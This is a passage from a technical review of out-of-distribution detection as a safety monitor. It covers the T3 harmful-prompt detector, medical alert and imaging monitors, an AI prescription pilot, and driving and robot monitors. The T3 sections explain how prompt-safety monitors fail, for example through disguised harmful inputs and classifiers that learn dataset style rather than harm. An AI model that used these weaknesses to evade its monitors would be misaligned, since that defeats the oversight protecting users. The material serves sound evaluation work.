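*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) introduces T3, a system that treats safety as an OOD detection problem and uses no guard model. Most tests used about 40,000 reference prompts from public collections of instructions and conversations, though performance levelled off after roughly 1,000.

T3 first passes each text through three encoders, which are models that turn a text into a vector. It scales each vector to length 1 and computes four features per encoder from the distances between neighbours. Two of them use a ball around each reference text that reaches as far as its k-th nearest reference neighbour:

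- Precision is 1 if the new text lies inside at least one of these balls, and 0 otherwise.
- Density is the number of balls that contain the new text, divided by k times the number of reference texts.

The other two use a ball around the new text that reaches as far as its k-th nearest neighbour among the other texts under test:

- Recall, which here has a different meaning from a monitor's recall, is the share of reference texts inside that ball.
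- Coverage is 1 if the ball contains any reference text, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that k is 1 and that three reference texts lie at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, so their balls have radii of 1, 1 and 2. A new text at 1.5 lies inside two of the balls, which gives it a precision of 1 and a density of 2/3. A new text at 6 lies inside none, so its precision and density are both 0. If these are the only two texts under test, the ball around 6 has a radius of 4.5 and contains the reference text at 3, so the text at 6 has a coverage of 1. If another new text arrives at 6.5, the ball around 6 shrinks to a radius of 0.5 and the coverage drops to 0, so the text at 6 looks less familiar even though it has not changed.

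The three encoders together produce twelve numbers for each text. T3 fits a density model to these numbers using only safe texts. The model is either a Gaussian mixture or a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the safe examples. T3 treats a text that fits the model poorly as a potential threat.

### Results on harmful text

Ganguly and colleagues define FPR95 as the share of safe prompts that T3 flags when it catches 95% of harmful ones, but their figures appear to give the share of harmful prompts that T3 misses when it accepts 95% of safe ones. In a test with 46 harmful and 250 safe prompts, the FPR95 is 4.35%, which matches 2 of the 46 harmful prompts but no whole number of the 250 safe ones. On OR-Bench it is 22.17%, which matches 133 of the 600 toxic prompts but no whole number of the 1,500 safe ones. If the figures do measure missed harmful prompts,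 the paper's reported 10- to 40-fold cut in false positives is instead a cut in missed harmful prompts at a false positive rate of 5%.

The table follows this interpretation and uses the support vector machine. The last column gives the best result from any guard model or commercial moderation service in the comparison.

| Harmful texts | T3: AUROC | T3: harmful texts missed | Best alternative: AUROC |
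|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break workplace (HR) policies | 0.998 | 0.4% | 0.83 |
| Offensive social-media posts (OffensEval) | 0.99 | 2% | 0.92 |
| Toxic comments (Civil Comments) | 0.97 | 17% | 0.97 |
| AdvBench | 0.96 | 17% | 0.89 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.86 | 45% | 0.84 |
| HarmBench | 0.81 | 59% | 0.89 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.76 | 68% | 0.88 |
| BeaverTails | 0.61 | 88% | 0.85 |
| XSTest | 0.58 | 88% | 0.84 |

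T3 did very well on offensive posts and policy violations. On the last four sets, which test harmful requests to a chatbot, guard models or moderation services ranked prompts better. Using the other density model raised T3's AUROC on the last three sets to between 0.68 and 0.83, still below the best alternative.

Some of T3's success may also depend on testing many harmful texts together. T3 missed between 21% and 35% of harmful texts on four toxicity and safety sets when it used only precision and density, which do not depend on the other texts under test. When it also used recall and coverage, it missed less than 2%. A benchmark contains hundreds or thousands of harmful texts from one source, and these are likely to be one another's nearest neighbours. In a real service, harmful prompts are rare and arrive among ordinary ones, so recall and coverage might help much less.

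### Are harmful prompts really atypical?

The method assumes that safe prompts occupy a compact region and that harmful prompts fall outside it. As evidence, Ganguly and colleagues show that the vectors of 10,000 safe instructions lie in a thin shell around their mean, like the typical set of a high-dimensional Gaussian. This supports only the first assumption, because harmful prompts could lie in the same shell.

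In the T3 paper's comparison with simpler detectors, Mahalanobis distance, computed on one encoder's vectors, had an AUROC of 0.27 on AdvBench, 0.25 on BeaverTails and 0.22 on MaliciousInstruct. By that measure, the harmful requests usually looked more typical than safe prompts did, which counts against the assumption that harmful requests look atypical. T3's features separated the same requests from safe prompts much better, so whether a harmful prompt counts as atypical depends heavily on how the developer measures typicality. An adversary may also disguise a harmful input as an ordinary one, and testing on a fixed set of prompts can't establish how often that would succeed.

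### Harm, or only source and style?

In most of the T3 tests, the safe texts come from collections of instructions and the harmful ones from other sources. OffensEval, for instance, consists of social-media posts. A detector that only distinguished social-media posts from instructions would also score well. To rule this out, the test would need inoffensive posts from the same source.

Classifiers trained to detect malicious prompts can perform worse on prompts from new datasets. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on an LLM's activations to detect malicious prompts from 18 datasets. The AUROC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, but fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out each whole dataset in turn. Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier could often infer the label by recognising the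 dataset. Another classifier identified the dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used some of the same datasets as T3 to test the effect of style. They trained a classifier on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to separate safe instructions in Alpaca from harmful requests in AdvBench, and it recognised 99.5% of the harmful requests. Then they had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with harmless content, such as making bread, while keeping the grammar and length. The classifier recognised only 20.6% of these rewritten requests as harmless. After a further rewrite changed their sentence form but not their meaning, it recognised 96.0% as harmless, so it had evidently learned the form of AdvBench requests more than their harmfulness.

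Neither study tested an OOD detector, but an OOD detector has no labels showing which differences matter, so style should mislead it at least as easily. T3's AUROC of 0.96 on AdvBench could come from detecting harm, sentence form or both.

In two of the T3 experiments, the safe and harmful texts came from the same source. On OR-Bench, with 3,500 of the benchmark's own safe prompts as reference data, T3 reached an AUROC of 0.93, about the same as the best guard model. It missed 25% of the toxic prompts, compared with 15% for Llama Guard 3. T3 can therefore detect more than broad differences between sources, although the safe and toxic prompts may still differ in style. The other experiment used HH-RLHF conversations, treating the responses people preferred as safe and those they rejected as harmful. The AUROC was about 0.5 for T3 and every other method. Ganguly and colleagues attribute this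 to the reference data, because many of the preferred responses contain profanity and the two responses in a pair are often nearly identical. They conclude that T3 works only when its safe examples are actually safe. However, they also list HH-RLHF among the reference data for their toxicity tests.

### Harmful and harmless text in other languages

On toxic prompts in 14 languages, T3's AUROC stayed between 0.977 and 0.982. Ganguly and colleagues take this as evidence that the encoders represent harmful content similarly in every language, and that one model could enforce the same standard worldwide. This seems to conflict with the results from MOOD, where the Mahalanobis distance monitor flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations that differed from familiar ones only in language.

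T3's tests compare toxic prompts in each language with safe prompts from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations. They don't include harmless prompts from the multilingual collection that supplied the toxic ones, so a detector that flagged everything in Hindi would score very well on toxic Hindi prompts. The AUROC was just as high for English, so language can't be the whole explanation. But the toxic and safe English prompts also came from different collections, and the detector may have been picking up that difference. A high AUROC across languages is therefore compatible with many false alarms for people who write in languages other than English.

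T3 may still handle new languages better than the Mahalanobis detector in MOOD. At least one of T3's encoders is designed for many languages, so it may place a harmless Hindi question near a similar English one. MOOD's detector uses activations from a guard model whose safety training included no Swahili. T3's reference data may also contain more text in other languages than its paper suggests. *SafeThinker* (2026) describes the first OpenAssistant collection as covering 35 languages, and T3 used 30,000 prompts from its successor with no stated language filter. Running T3 on harmless prompts in each language would show how well it handles them.

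### Checks during generation

T3 can also check an answer while a model is still writing it. Ganguly and colleagues built it into vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. About every 20 tokens, the system collects the unfinished answers, scores them in batches of 32 and stops any that T3 flags. The scoring runs partly while the graphics processor would otherwise be idle. When too few answers are available to fill a batch, the system can postpone the check, so a user may see some of a harmful passage before the system stops the answer.

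With the monitor running, generation took 6.44 seconds instead of 6.34 for 500 prompts (1.5% longer) and 40.29 seconds instead of 38.01 for 5,000 prompts (6.0% longer). The answers came from OPT-125M, which has 125 million parameters, far fewer than T3's own encoders. The researchers chose it because its speed makes it a demanding test for the monitor. A large model would take longer over each token, which should make the percentage slowdown smaller, but it might also leave less idle time on the processor. The experiment doesn't show which effect would be stronger.

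The test measured speed, not whether T3 stopped the right answers. Each additional check also adds a chance of a false alarm. A 240-token answer would go through 12 checks. If each check flagged 5% of safe texts and the errors were independent, 46% of safe answers would be stopped. Successive checks cover mostly the same text, so the real figure would lie between 5% and 46%. To control this rate, a developer would have to set the threshold using the highest score that each safe answer reaches while the model is writing it.

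## Evidence from medicine

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a model that warned staff when a patient might have sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic Systems had developed the model, and many US hospitals used it. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy et al., 2021) reports that the model was raising false alerts because COVID-19 had changed the hospital's mix of patients, and with it the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

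The case predates clinical foundation models but is unusually well documented. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the sepsis model's alerts before and after the first COVID-19 cases. Three weeks before, the model produced 953 alerts a day among 10,159 patients, or 9%. Three weeks after, it produced 1,363 a day among 6,634 patients, or 21%. Michigan paused the alerts after nurses reported that there were too many. Wong and colleagues did not measure how many alerts were correct. Some of the extra alerts may have been justified, because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker on average.

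An OOD detector that scored one patient at a time might have missed this change. A temperature of 39°C is no more unusual during a pandemic than before it. The pandemic changed the probability that such a temperature indicated bacterial sepsis, P(y|x), which a score for how unusual x is cannot detect. Comparing each week's patients with those of earlier weeks could at least have shown that the mix of patients had changed.

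A sepsis model can also fail on familiar patients. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that a proprietary sepsis tool did no better than a coin toss when tested using only data from before patients received treatments or medical tests.

### How medical inputs become unfamiliar

Most of the examples in the table below come from Finlayson and colleagues. The misplaced X-ray comes from *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). The last column is an inference from how the scores work.

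| Change | Example | Could a detector notice it from one case? |
|---|---|---|
| New equipment | A hip-fracture model turns out to rely on particular scanner models | Often, if the new images look different |
| New software | An update to the records system redefines a variable | Only if the values become unusual |
| New patients | An urban hospital takes over rural clinics | Only for patients unlike any in the reference data |
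| New disease | A pandemic begins | Only if it differs visibly from known diseases |
| New behaviour | A celebrity's diagnosis leads people with few symptoms to seek tests | Rarely, because each person looks ordinary |
| Wrong input | A chest X-ray enters a system for eye scans | Usually |

Moving a model to another hospital can involve several of these changes at once. The review *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* warns that a model trained at one large cancer centre may fail in a community hospital, where the scanners, contrast agents and patients differ. In hospital records, however, *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* found that models transferred from academic to community hospitals but not the other way round. A developer therefore cannot assume that training on the larger hospital's data is either safer or riskier.

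The same study looked for shifts in groups of patients. It found none when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, although Finlayson and colleagues list this change as one that alters what a result means. It did find shifts at another hospital when the number of times two other blood tests were done changed. The researchers imitated live monitoring by moving a 14-day window through records from 2015 to 2020, so no hospital could have acted on the warnings.

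### Unfamiliar cancers on tissue slides

Pathologists diagnose many cancers from stained tissue, which scanners turn into images with billions of pixels. Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, built a detector called ZIO on two vision-language foundation models for pathology. Like CLIP, these models represent images and text as vectors that a developer can compare. For each familiar diagnosis c, ZIO averages the vector for the diagnosis's name, t_c, with the vector for a single example slide, v_c, and scales the result to length 1:

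w_c = (v_c + t_c) / ‖v_c + t_c‖

A new slide with vector z then gets the score S(x) = −max (z·w_c), so a slide that matches none of the diagnoses gets a high score and is treated as unfamiliar. The method needs no further training.

In the main experiment, the familiar slides showed the two most common types of non-small-cell lung cancer. The next table gives results with TITAN, a model that produces one vector for each whole slide. The detector's threshold accepts 95% of familiar slides and holds back the other 5%. The ranges cover different collections of slides.

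| OOD slides | AUROC | OOD slides accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue with a different kind of stain | 1.00 | 0.1% |
| Brain cancer (glioblastoma) | 0.99 | 4–5% |
| Colon cancer | 0.97–0.99 | 6–22% |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.97 | 17–19% |
| Breast cancer | 0.95–0.96 | 23–27% |
| Melanoma | 0.95 | 34% |
| Cancer of the uterus | 0.94 | 38% |

Kahya and colleagues classed melanoma and uterine cancer as far-OOD, because they differ biologically from lung cancer, and colon, pancreatic and breast cancers as near-OOD. The detector missed more of the far-OOD cases than the near-OOD ones, although the far-OOD cases were supposed to be easier to detect. Medical knowledge about which diseases are alike therefore doesn't reliably predict which ones a detector will confuse.

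Differences between collections do not seem to explain the detector's good results. Some of the colon, pancreatic and breast slides came from the same collection as the familiar lung slides, and the detector separated them from the lung slides about as well as it did those from other collections. But because the familiar slides all came from one collection, the 5% false positive rate may not hold for ordinary lung cancer slides stained and scanned at another hospital.

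Unfamiliar conditions within the lung are a harder and more realistic test. The detector's AUROC was above 0.97 for two groups of non-cancerous conditions, although these slides came from a different collection than the familiar ones. For rare lung cancers, it was 0.87. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, the detector would catch only about half of the rare cancers while flagging 5% of ordinary slides. Mahalanobis distance, the best of the five older methods in that comparison, had an AUROC of 0.80 on the rare cancers.

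The detector rejected far more OOD slides with TITAN than with CONCH, the other foundation model, which produces vectors for small patches of a slide. It accepted 6% of the colon cancer slides from the same collection as the lung slides with TITAN, and 80% with CONCH. In another experiment, the familiar slides showed seven rare types of brain tumour and the OOD slides showed the other 118 types in the collection. The detector accepted 28% of the OOD slides with TITAN and 71% with CONCH. Kahya and colleagues suggest that small patches lack the surrounding tissue needed to tell similar tumours apart.

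ZIO outperformed 40 other detectors overall, but the comparison may exaggerate its advantage. To run most of the other detectors, the researchers trained a ResNet-18 image classifier on the foundation models' vectors. They acknowledge that pathology systems more often use a simpler classifier, and those detectors might do better with one.

A lung cancer classifier with two labels always mislabels a breast cancer slide, so every OOD slide that ZIO caught would have been misclassified. The study did not test whether the classifier would have misclassified the lung slides that ZIO held back. All the slides came from research archives, so the study also cannot show how often OOD slides would occur in a working laboratory.

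### Failed outlines on liver scans

*A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* (Bennett, Woodland and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors against a model's actual failures. The model outlines the liver on CT scans to help doctors measure its volume and plan surgery. It is a specialised network trained on 2,840 scans, not a foundation model, but the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas had already deployed it.

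The test used one scan each from 400 patients in the centre's own database and 100 patients scanned at 69 sites in seven countries. Two radiologists and a radiology researcher rated each outline. An outline failed if at least two of them judged that it needed major editing, meaning changes on at least 10% of the slices that show the liver. Outlines failed for 13 of the centre's own patients and 5 of the others. Common causes included enlarged livers, multiple cysts and widespread tumours.

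The best detector uses five versions of the model trained on different portions of the data. Each version outlines the liver. For each pair of outlines, the detector measures the fraction of the surface on which they agree to within 2 millimetres. The score is 1 minus the average fraction across the ten pairs. If nine pairs agree everywhere and one pair agrees on 95% of the surface, the average is 0.995 and the score is 0.005. This exceeds the threshold of 0.0033, so the detector flags the scan.

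| Detector | Internal failures caught (of 13) | Good internal outlines flagged | External failures caught (of 5) | Good external outlines flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 7 | 20% | 2 | 48% |
| Softmax with temperature scaling | 2 | 4% | 1 | 17% |
| Energy | 4 | 15% | 0 | 40% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 10 | 37% | 5 | 46% |
| Overlap in volume between outlines | 11 | 23% | 5 | 24% |
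| Agreement between surfaces | 13 | 12% | 5 | 23% |

Comparing surfaces caught all 18 failures, a recall of 100%. Bennett and colleagues give a confidence interval of 100% to 100%, but they computed it by resampling their data, which contained no misses. The exact 95% confidence interval for 18 out of 18 is about 81% to 100%.

On the internal scans, the detector also flagged about 46 of the 387 good outlines, so only 13 of the 59 outlines it flagged (22%) were failures. A reviewer who checked only the flagged scans, 15% of the total, would still have found every failure. How much time this saves depends on whether doctors already check every outline before using it.

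The external scans came from different countries and a wider range of scanners, but the model's outlines were rated about as highly on them as on internal scans, averaging 4.49 out of 5 compared with 4.47. The detector still flagged 23% of the good outlines on external scans, compared with 12% on internal ones. Patients scanned elsewhere would therefore have faced more delays for review, even though their outlines were no worse.

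These figures also depend on how failure is defined. The more experienced radiologist rated 10% of the internal outlines as failures, compared with 3% by majority vote, so some apparent false alarms may have been justified. That radiologist alone labelled the separate set of 400 scans that the researchers used to choose thresholds. They picked the threshold with the largest gap between recall and the false positive rate, a rule that ignores how rare failures are. They also warn that a hospital may have to find and label new failures whenever it updates the model.

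### Medical models that answer in words

Much of the evidence on medical VLMs and LLMs concerns whether the model itself declines to answer. Yang and colleagues describe CARES, a benchmark that tests whether medical models can recognise images very different from their training images. Leading VLMs perform poorly on rare anatomy and wrong body parts, so there is little reason to rely on this ability.

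A related problem arises when a text question lacks essential information. *Abstain-R1* (2026) presents a model trained to refuse unanswerable questions and explain why. In one medical example from the paper, this model pointed out the missing information, while other models filled in unstated details and chose a diagnosis. A single example cannot show how common this behaviour is.

*Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) presents MedAbstain, a larger test built from multiple-choice medical questions. Some versions of the questions omit crucial context, and the test checks whether models choose an explicit option to abstain. The paper measures uncertainty with conformal prediction, which uses questions with known answers to set a probability cutoff. If the correct option receives a probability of at least 8% on 90% of those questions, for example, the method keeps every option that meets this cutoff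 on a new question. The model can answer if one diagnosis remains, but has good reason to abstain if four do.

The kept options include the right answer about 90% of the time, but only if new questions come from the same distribution as the earlier ones. A clinical assistant loses that guarantee when it receives a question outside its specialty. An OOD detector could check for this first, but it might fail to flag questions with missing information, because a question about chest pain can look ordinary without the patient's test results. A hospital would also need to test the detector on questions from other specialties, since the score that worked best for Zhang and colleagues' mathematics model failed for their law model.

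### What clinicians do with the flags

In the slide and liver studies, researchers computed the flags after the fact, so no clinician received them while treating a patient. Neither study measured patient outcomes, so high recall in either is not evidence that patients did better. The monitoring study that replayed hospital records also did not measure how clinicians responded. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review of radiology models in general, found that none of the studies it covered used a model prospectively in a live clinical setting.

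In the sepsis case, nurses complained about the alerts and the hospital turned them off, which removed any correct alerts along with the spurious ones. Wong and colleagues add that even accurate alerts can disrupt care when staff are short of time. They also note that, as of 2021, sepsis warning systems had not reliably improved patient outcomes. Those systems are designed to detect a specific dangerous condition, whereas an OOD flag indicates only that a case is unusual, which gives a clinician less to act on.

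The burden is worse when errors are rare. *RadCoT* describes a system in which an LLM checks radiology reports for mistakes. Its flags create the same kind of work as an OOD detector's, although it is not one. Errors were more common in its test set than in routine practice, and a simulation showed that a smaller share of flags would be correct at realistic error rates. The researchers judged that the workload could be manageable for audits or for selected reports before a radiologist signs them. The system still missed about a quarter of complex interpretation errors.

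An out-of-distribution detector might also lead clinicians to check unflagged cases less carefully. Finlayson and colleagues cite evidence that radiologists became worse at finding disease on mammograms when they relied too heavily on computer-aided detection. Measuring the detector's effect on clinicians would require a trial that compares their decisions with and without it, including on the cases it misses.

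### Limiting the scope in advance

A developer can restrict what a system may do instead of detecting unfamiliar cases. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Utah allowed Nolla Health's AI to write first prescriptions for acne under physician oversight. The one-year pilot began in October 2026. According to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026), the system can choose only from preapproved skin treatments. It serves adults and does not cover severe acne or offer oral drugs. The *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) forbids the company from using the waiver for any service outside its proposal.

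Physician review loosens in stages, which ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes as follows:

| Stage | Patients | Review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | The AI issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
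| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

ASCO AI in Oncology gives a different schedule, with daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. Moving to the next stage requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

These conditions can rule out frequent problems but not rare ones. If 100 patients have no serious adverse events, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. With 500 patients, the upper limit falls to about 0.6%. Sampling is also a weak way to find isolated mistakes. If the system issued 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 10 were wrong, a random 10% sample would contain one of them on average and would miss all ten about 35% of the time.

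The restrictions apply mainly to what the system can prescribe. Patients still send photographs of their faces, and some may have a condition that resembles acne. A short list of skin treatments limits the harm from a wrong prescription, but it does not ensure that the AI recognises a different disease. The news accounts describe human safeguards for such cases and do not mention an OOD detector. Patients can message a physician at any time, and KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that those who do not improve go to a clinician. That route could delay care for a serious condition by several weeks.

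KSL adds that the company will report any outcomes it observes to the state each month. These reports could reveal harm, but without a comparison group they could not show whether patients did better than they would have with a dermatologist. Nolla Health says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier real cases, but this figure does not measure whether the patients' skin improved.

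Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* covers another, narrower Utah pilot, in which an AI renews existing prescriptions but cannot issue new ones, handle controlled drugs or change a treatment plan. A clinician has already diagnosed each patient, so the system does not have to identify an unfamiliar disease, but it still has to detect when a patient's condition has changed enough to make the old prescription unsafe.

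## Evidence from driving and robotics

A monitor for a vehicle or robot has to be fast as well as accurate, and the machine needs a safe action to take when the monitor flags a problem. A hospital can hold back a doubtful scan until a radiologist has looked at it, but a car at speed can't wait for a review, and stopping suddenly can itself cause a crash.

Developers narrow the problem by defining an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a vehicle may drive itself, such as particular roads, speeds, weather and times of day. Leaving this domain is different from meeting something unfamiliar within it. Suppose a robotaxi's domain is the mapped streets of one city in dry weather. If snow starts to fall, the car has left its domain, and a weather report can establish that without an OOD detector. A street one block beyond the mapped area is also outside the domain, but it may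 look just like the streets inside, so a detector that reads camera images would probably score it as familiar. Maps, clocks and weather reports can detect much of what takes a car outside its domain, but OOD detection is needed for unfamiliar things inside it, such as a sofa in the lane on a sunny afternoon.

### Flagging unusual camera images

Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, tested a monitor that works separately from the driving system. It uses a pretrained vision foundation model to turn each camera image into a vector. The developer fits a density model to the vectors of the driving system's training images, and the monitor flags new images whose vectors have low density under this model. The monitor doesn't read the driving system's activations, so it can work even when a supplier keeps that system's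 network secret.

The study compared four encoders: CLIP, DINO (which learned from images without labels), its successor DINOv2, and Grounding DINO (which learned to find objects described in words). It combined them with five ways of scoring a vector. Two use similarity to the training vectors or to their average, one draws a boundary around the training vectors, and one fits a mixture of bell-shaped clouds. The last is a normalising flow, a reversible function g that reshapes the training vectors into a standard bell curve N. The density is then

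p(f) = N(g(f)) × |det J(f)|

where the determinant of J, the matrix of g's derivatives, corrects for how much g stretches or squeezes the space. In one dimension, if g(f) = f/2, the density at f = 2 is N(1) × ½, or 0.121, and at f = 6 it is N(3) × ½, or 0.002. Glow, the model that rated house numbers as more likely than everyday photographs, is also a normalising flow, but it works on pixels rather than on an encoder's vectors.

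The main reference data were street scenes from Cityscapes, recorded in German cities. The table gives the percentage of unusual images the monitor accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. All results use the normalising flow and one large version of each encoder.

| Unusual images | Grounding DINO | CLIP | DINO | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects on the road, such as lost cargo | 16% | 37% | 59% | 46% |
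| Objects added by an image generator | 2% | 43% | 65% | 69% |
| Light artificial fog | 36% | 67% | 52% | 83% |
| Thick artificial fog | 0% | 21% | 9% | 54% |
| Artificial lens flare | 5% | 47% | 33% | 80% |
| Artificial raindrops on the lens | 0% | 4% | 0% | 35% |
| Real fog | 8% | 4% | 35% | 46% |
| Night | 2% | 23% | 27% | 31% |
| Real rain | 35% | 22% | 58% | 58% |
| Real snow | 4% | 3% | 34% | 28% |

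Grounding DINO does best overall, with strong results on night and snow. It lets through about a third of the images with light fog or real rain, where the change in appearance is milder. Its 2% on added objects is probably too optimistic, because the encoder may respond to traces of the editing as well as to the object. The 16% on real objects is more informative, although those photographs come from different drives than the familiar ones, and the monitor may be responding to that difference too.

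The best result also depends on the right pair of encoder and density model. The study covers 95 combinations, using 19 encoder versions. Grounding DINO accepts 58% of the images with added objects when the mixture of clouds replaces the flow. For CLIP on real objects, the mixture works better than the flow, with 23% accepted instead of 37%.

Keser and colleagues compared their monitor with seven older OOD detectors run on a network that labels road scenes. The energy score was no better than chance on any of the four test sets. GradNorm, which uses the size of the changes training would make to the network's weights, accepted 6% of images with thick fog and none with artificial rain, but it accepted 43% of images with real objects and 94% of those with added objects.

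The older detectors used a smaller network than Grounding DINO's encoder, so size may explain part of the gap. A fairer test of broad pretraining compares two ResNet-50 networks, one from CLIP and one trained only on ImageNet, both with the mixture of clouds. The CLIP network accepted fewer images with real objects (36% compared with 62%) but more with thick fog (47% compared with 28%) and artificial rain (43% compared with 23%). Broad pretraining seems to help with new objects, but not necessarily with weather.

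### Unusual images and labelling errors

The same study tested whether a driving system tends to get unfamiliar images wrong. The researchers used three networks that label every pixel of an image as road, car, person and so on. The networks were trained on Cityscapes and tested on images from roads in India. The monitor ranked the Indian images by similarity to Cityscapes, and the researchers kept only the most similar ones. The table shows the average overlap between the predicted and correct areas for each category, where 100% is perfect.

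| Images kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.6% | 45.9% | 34.2% |
| Most similar 75% | 44.7% | 46.8% | 35.4% |
| Most similar 50% | 46.9% | 48.4% | 36.6% |
| Most similar 25% | 49.4% | 50.5% | 38.4% |

Discarding images at random would leave these figures about the same, so the monitor's score does carry some information about errors. But after discarding three quarters of the images, the networks gained only 4 to 6 points, and their labels on the rest were still poor. A car that ignored three of every four frames would also need something else to drive it during those frames. Overlap is only a rough guide to danger, because it counts pixels and a child in the road may fill very few of them.

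### A fast check followed by slower reasoning

Many unusual scenes are harmless, and a density score cannot be used to separate them from dangerous ones. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP, a system that uses language models for both a fast check for unfamiliarity and a slower judgement about danger.

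An object detector first lists in words what the camera sees, and a small language model turns the list into a vector e. The system compares e with stored vectors e₁, …, e_N from ordinary operation. The simplest score is

S = −max cos(e, e_i)

which is high when nothing in the machine's experience resembles the scene. The experiments used the five closest matches instead of one. The system flags a scene that scores as less familiar than 95% of the stored ones.

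A flag starts a larger LLM, which reads the description and either lets the machine continue or picks a fallback from a list, such as landing a drone in a nearby field. Meanwhile, the controller keeps the fallbacks available by planning a path to each safe area and making all the paths share their first K time steps, where K is the longest the LLM may take to answer. The drone follows the shared stretch, usually slowing down, and can still branch off to any safe area when the answer arrives.

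Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone reaches the chosen area within T + 1 time steps of the flag, where T is the length of the plan. The proof assumes that a workable plan exists at the start, that the LLM answers in time and that the drone moves as its model predicts. It does not cover dangers that the fast check misses or bad choices by the LLM. In 500 simulated flights, AESOP always reached the area the LLM had chosen. A planner that ignored the LLM's delay succeeded in 23% of flights, and one that looked for an escape only after detecting a danger succeeded in 15%.

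The researchers tested the fast check on simulated driving scenes modelled on real failures, such as a billboard showing a stop sign or a truck carrying unlit traffic lights.

| Monitor | Dangerous scenes caught | Ordinary scenes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance in the car's object detector | 40% | 13% |
| GPT-4, given a list of objects | 74% | 19% |
| GPT-4V, given the image and reasoning step by step | 89% | 10% |
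| Fast check with MPNet, a small language model | 69% | 5% |
| Fast check with Mistral, a larger language model | 95% | 5% |
| Fast check with CLIP image vectors | 86% | 5% |
| The same CLIP check, with reference data from other routes | 99% | 57% |

Comparing a scene with past experience worked better than asking GPT-4 whether it was odd. The two language-model checks had an advantage, though, because the simulator gave them a correct list of objects, which a real camera system would have to produce itself. The last two rows differ only in the reference data. When that data came from routes that never passed an anomaly, the CLIP check flagged more than half of the ordinary scenes because any new street looked unfamiliar. The Mahalanobis detector in the MOOD benchmark had the same problem with harmless Swahili conversations.

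The slower judgement was useful but fallible. Given written descriptions of unusual scenes for an air taxi, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning chose a fallback in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, did so in 52% and 46% of the same cases, which is close to guessing. Current models would probably judge better, but an onboard computer may not run them quickly enough.

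### How much road a decision uses

A car that travels at speed v, takes a time t to react and then brakes at a constant rate a needs a stopping distance of

d = vt + v² / 2a

In Sinha and colleagues' drone tests, the object detector and fast check together took about 0.05 seconds on the small onboard computer, and the whole system could run about ten times a second. Over the internet, GPT-3.5 Turbo took an average of 3.1 seconds to answer and GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds, both reasoning step by step. The table applies these times to a car, allowing 0.1 seconds for the fast check and assuming firm braking at 6 m/s² on a dry road.

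| Response to the flag | Distance from 50 km/h | Distance from 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Brake firmly at once | 17 m | 67 m |
| Slow gently (2 m/s²) for 3.1 seconds, then brake firmly | 40 m | 118 m |
| Keep going for 3.1 seconds, then brake firmly | 61 m | 153 m |
| Keep going for 18.9 seconds, then brake firmly | 280 m | 592 m |

If the sofa comes into view 100 metres ahead, a car at 50 km/h can wait for the faster LLM to answer, but a car at 100 km/h has to brake before the answer arrives. The planner also has to allow for the slowest likely answer rather than the average one, which requires more distance.

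Braking firmly at every flag would also be impractical. A check that flags 5% of ordinary scenes and runs ten times a second would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. The developer could require five flags in a row, which would delay braking by 0.4 seconds, or 11 metres at 100 km/h. This may remove fewer false alarms than expected, because consecutive images are nearly identical and a harmless oddity usually stays in view. Slowing gently makes each false alarm less disruptive, but a vehicle on a busy road would still need a much stricter threshold than the one in these experiments. Stopping in a live traffic lane is also dangerous, and reaching the roadside takes longer.

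### Failure detection for robot models

Robot arms usually move slowly enough to stop safely, so the main difficulty is knowing when to stop them. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces movements for a robot. According to *SAFE* (2025), such models succeed at 80–90% of the tasks they were trained on and 30–60% of new ones. A monitor that treated every new task as a failure would therefore stop many attempts that would have succeeded.

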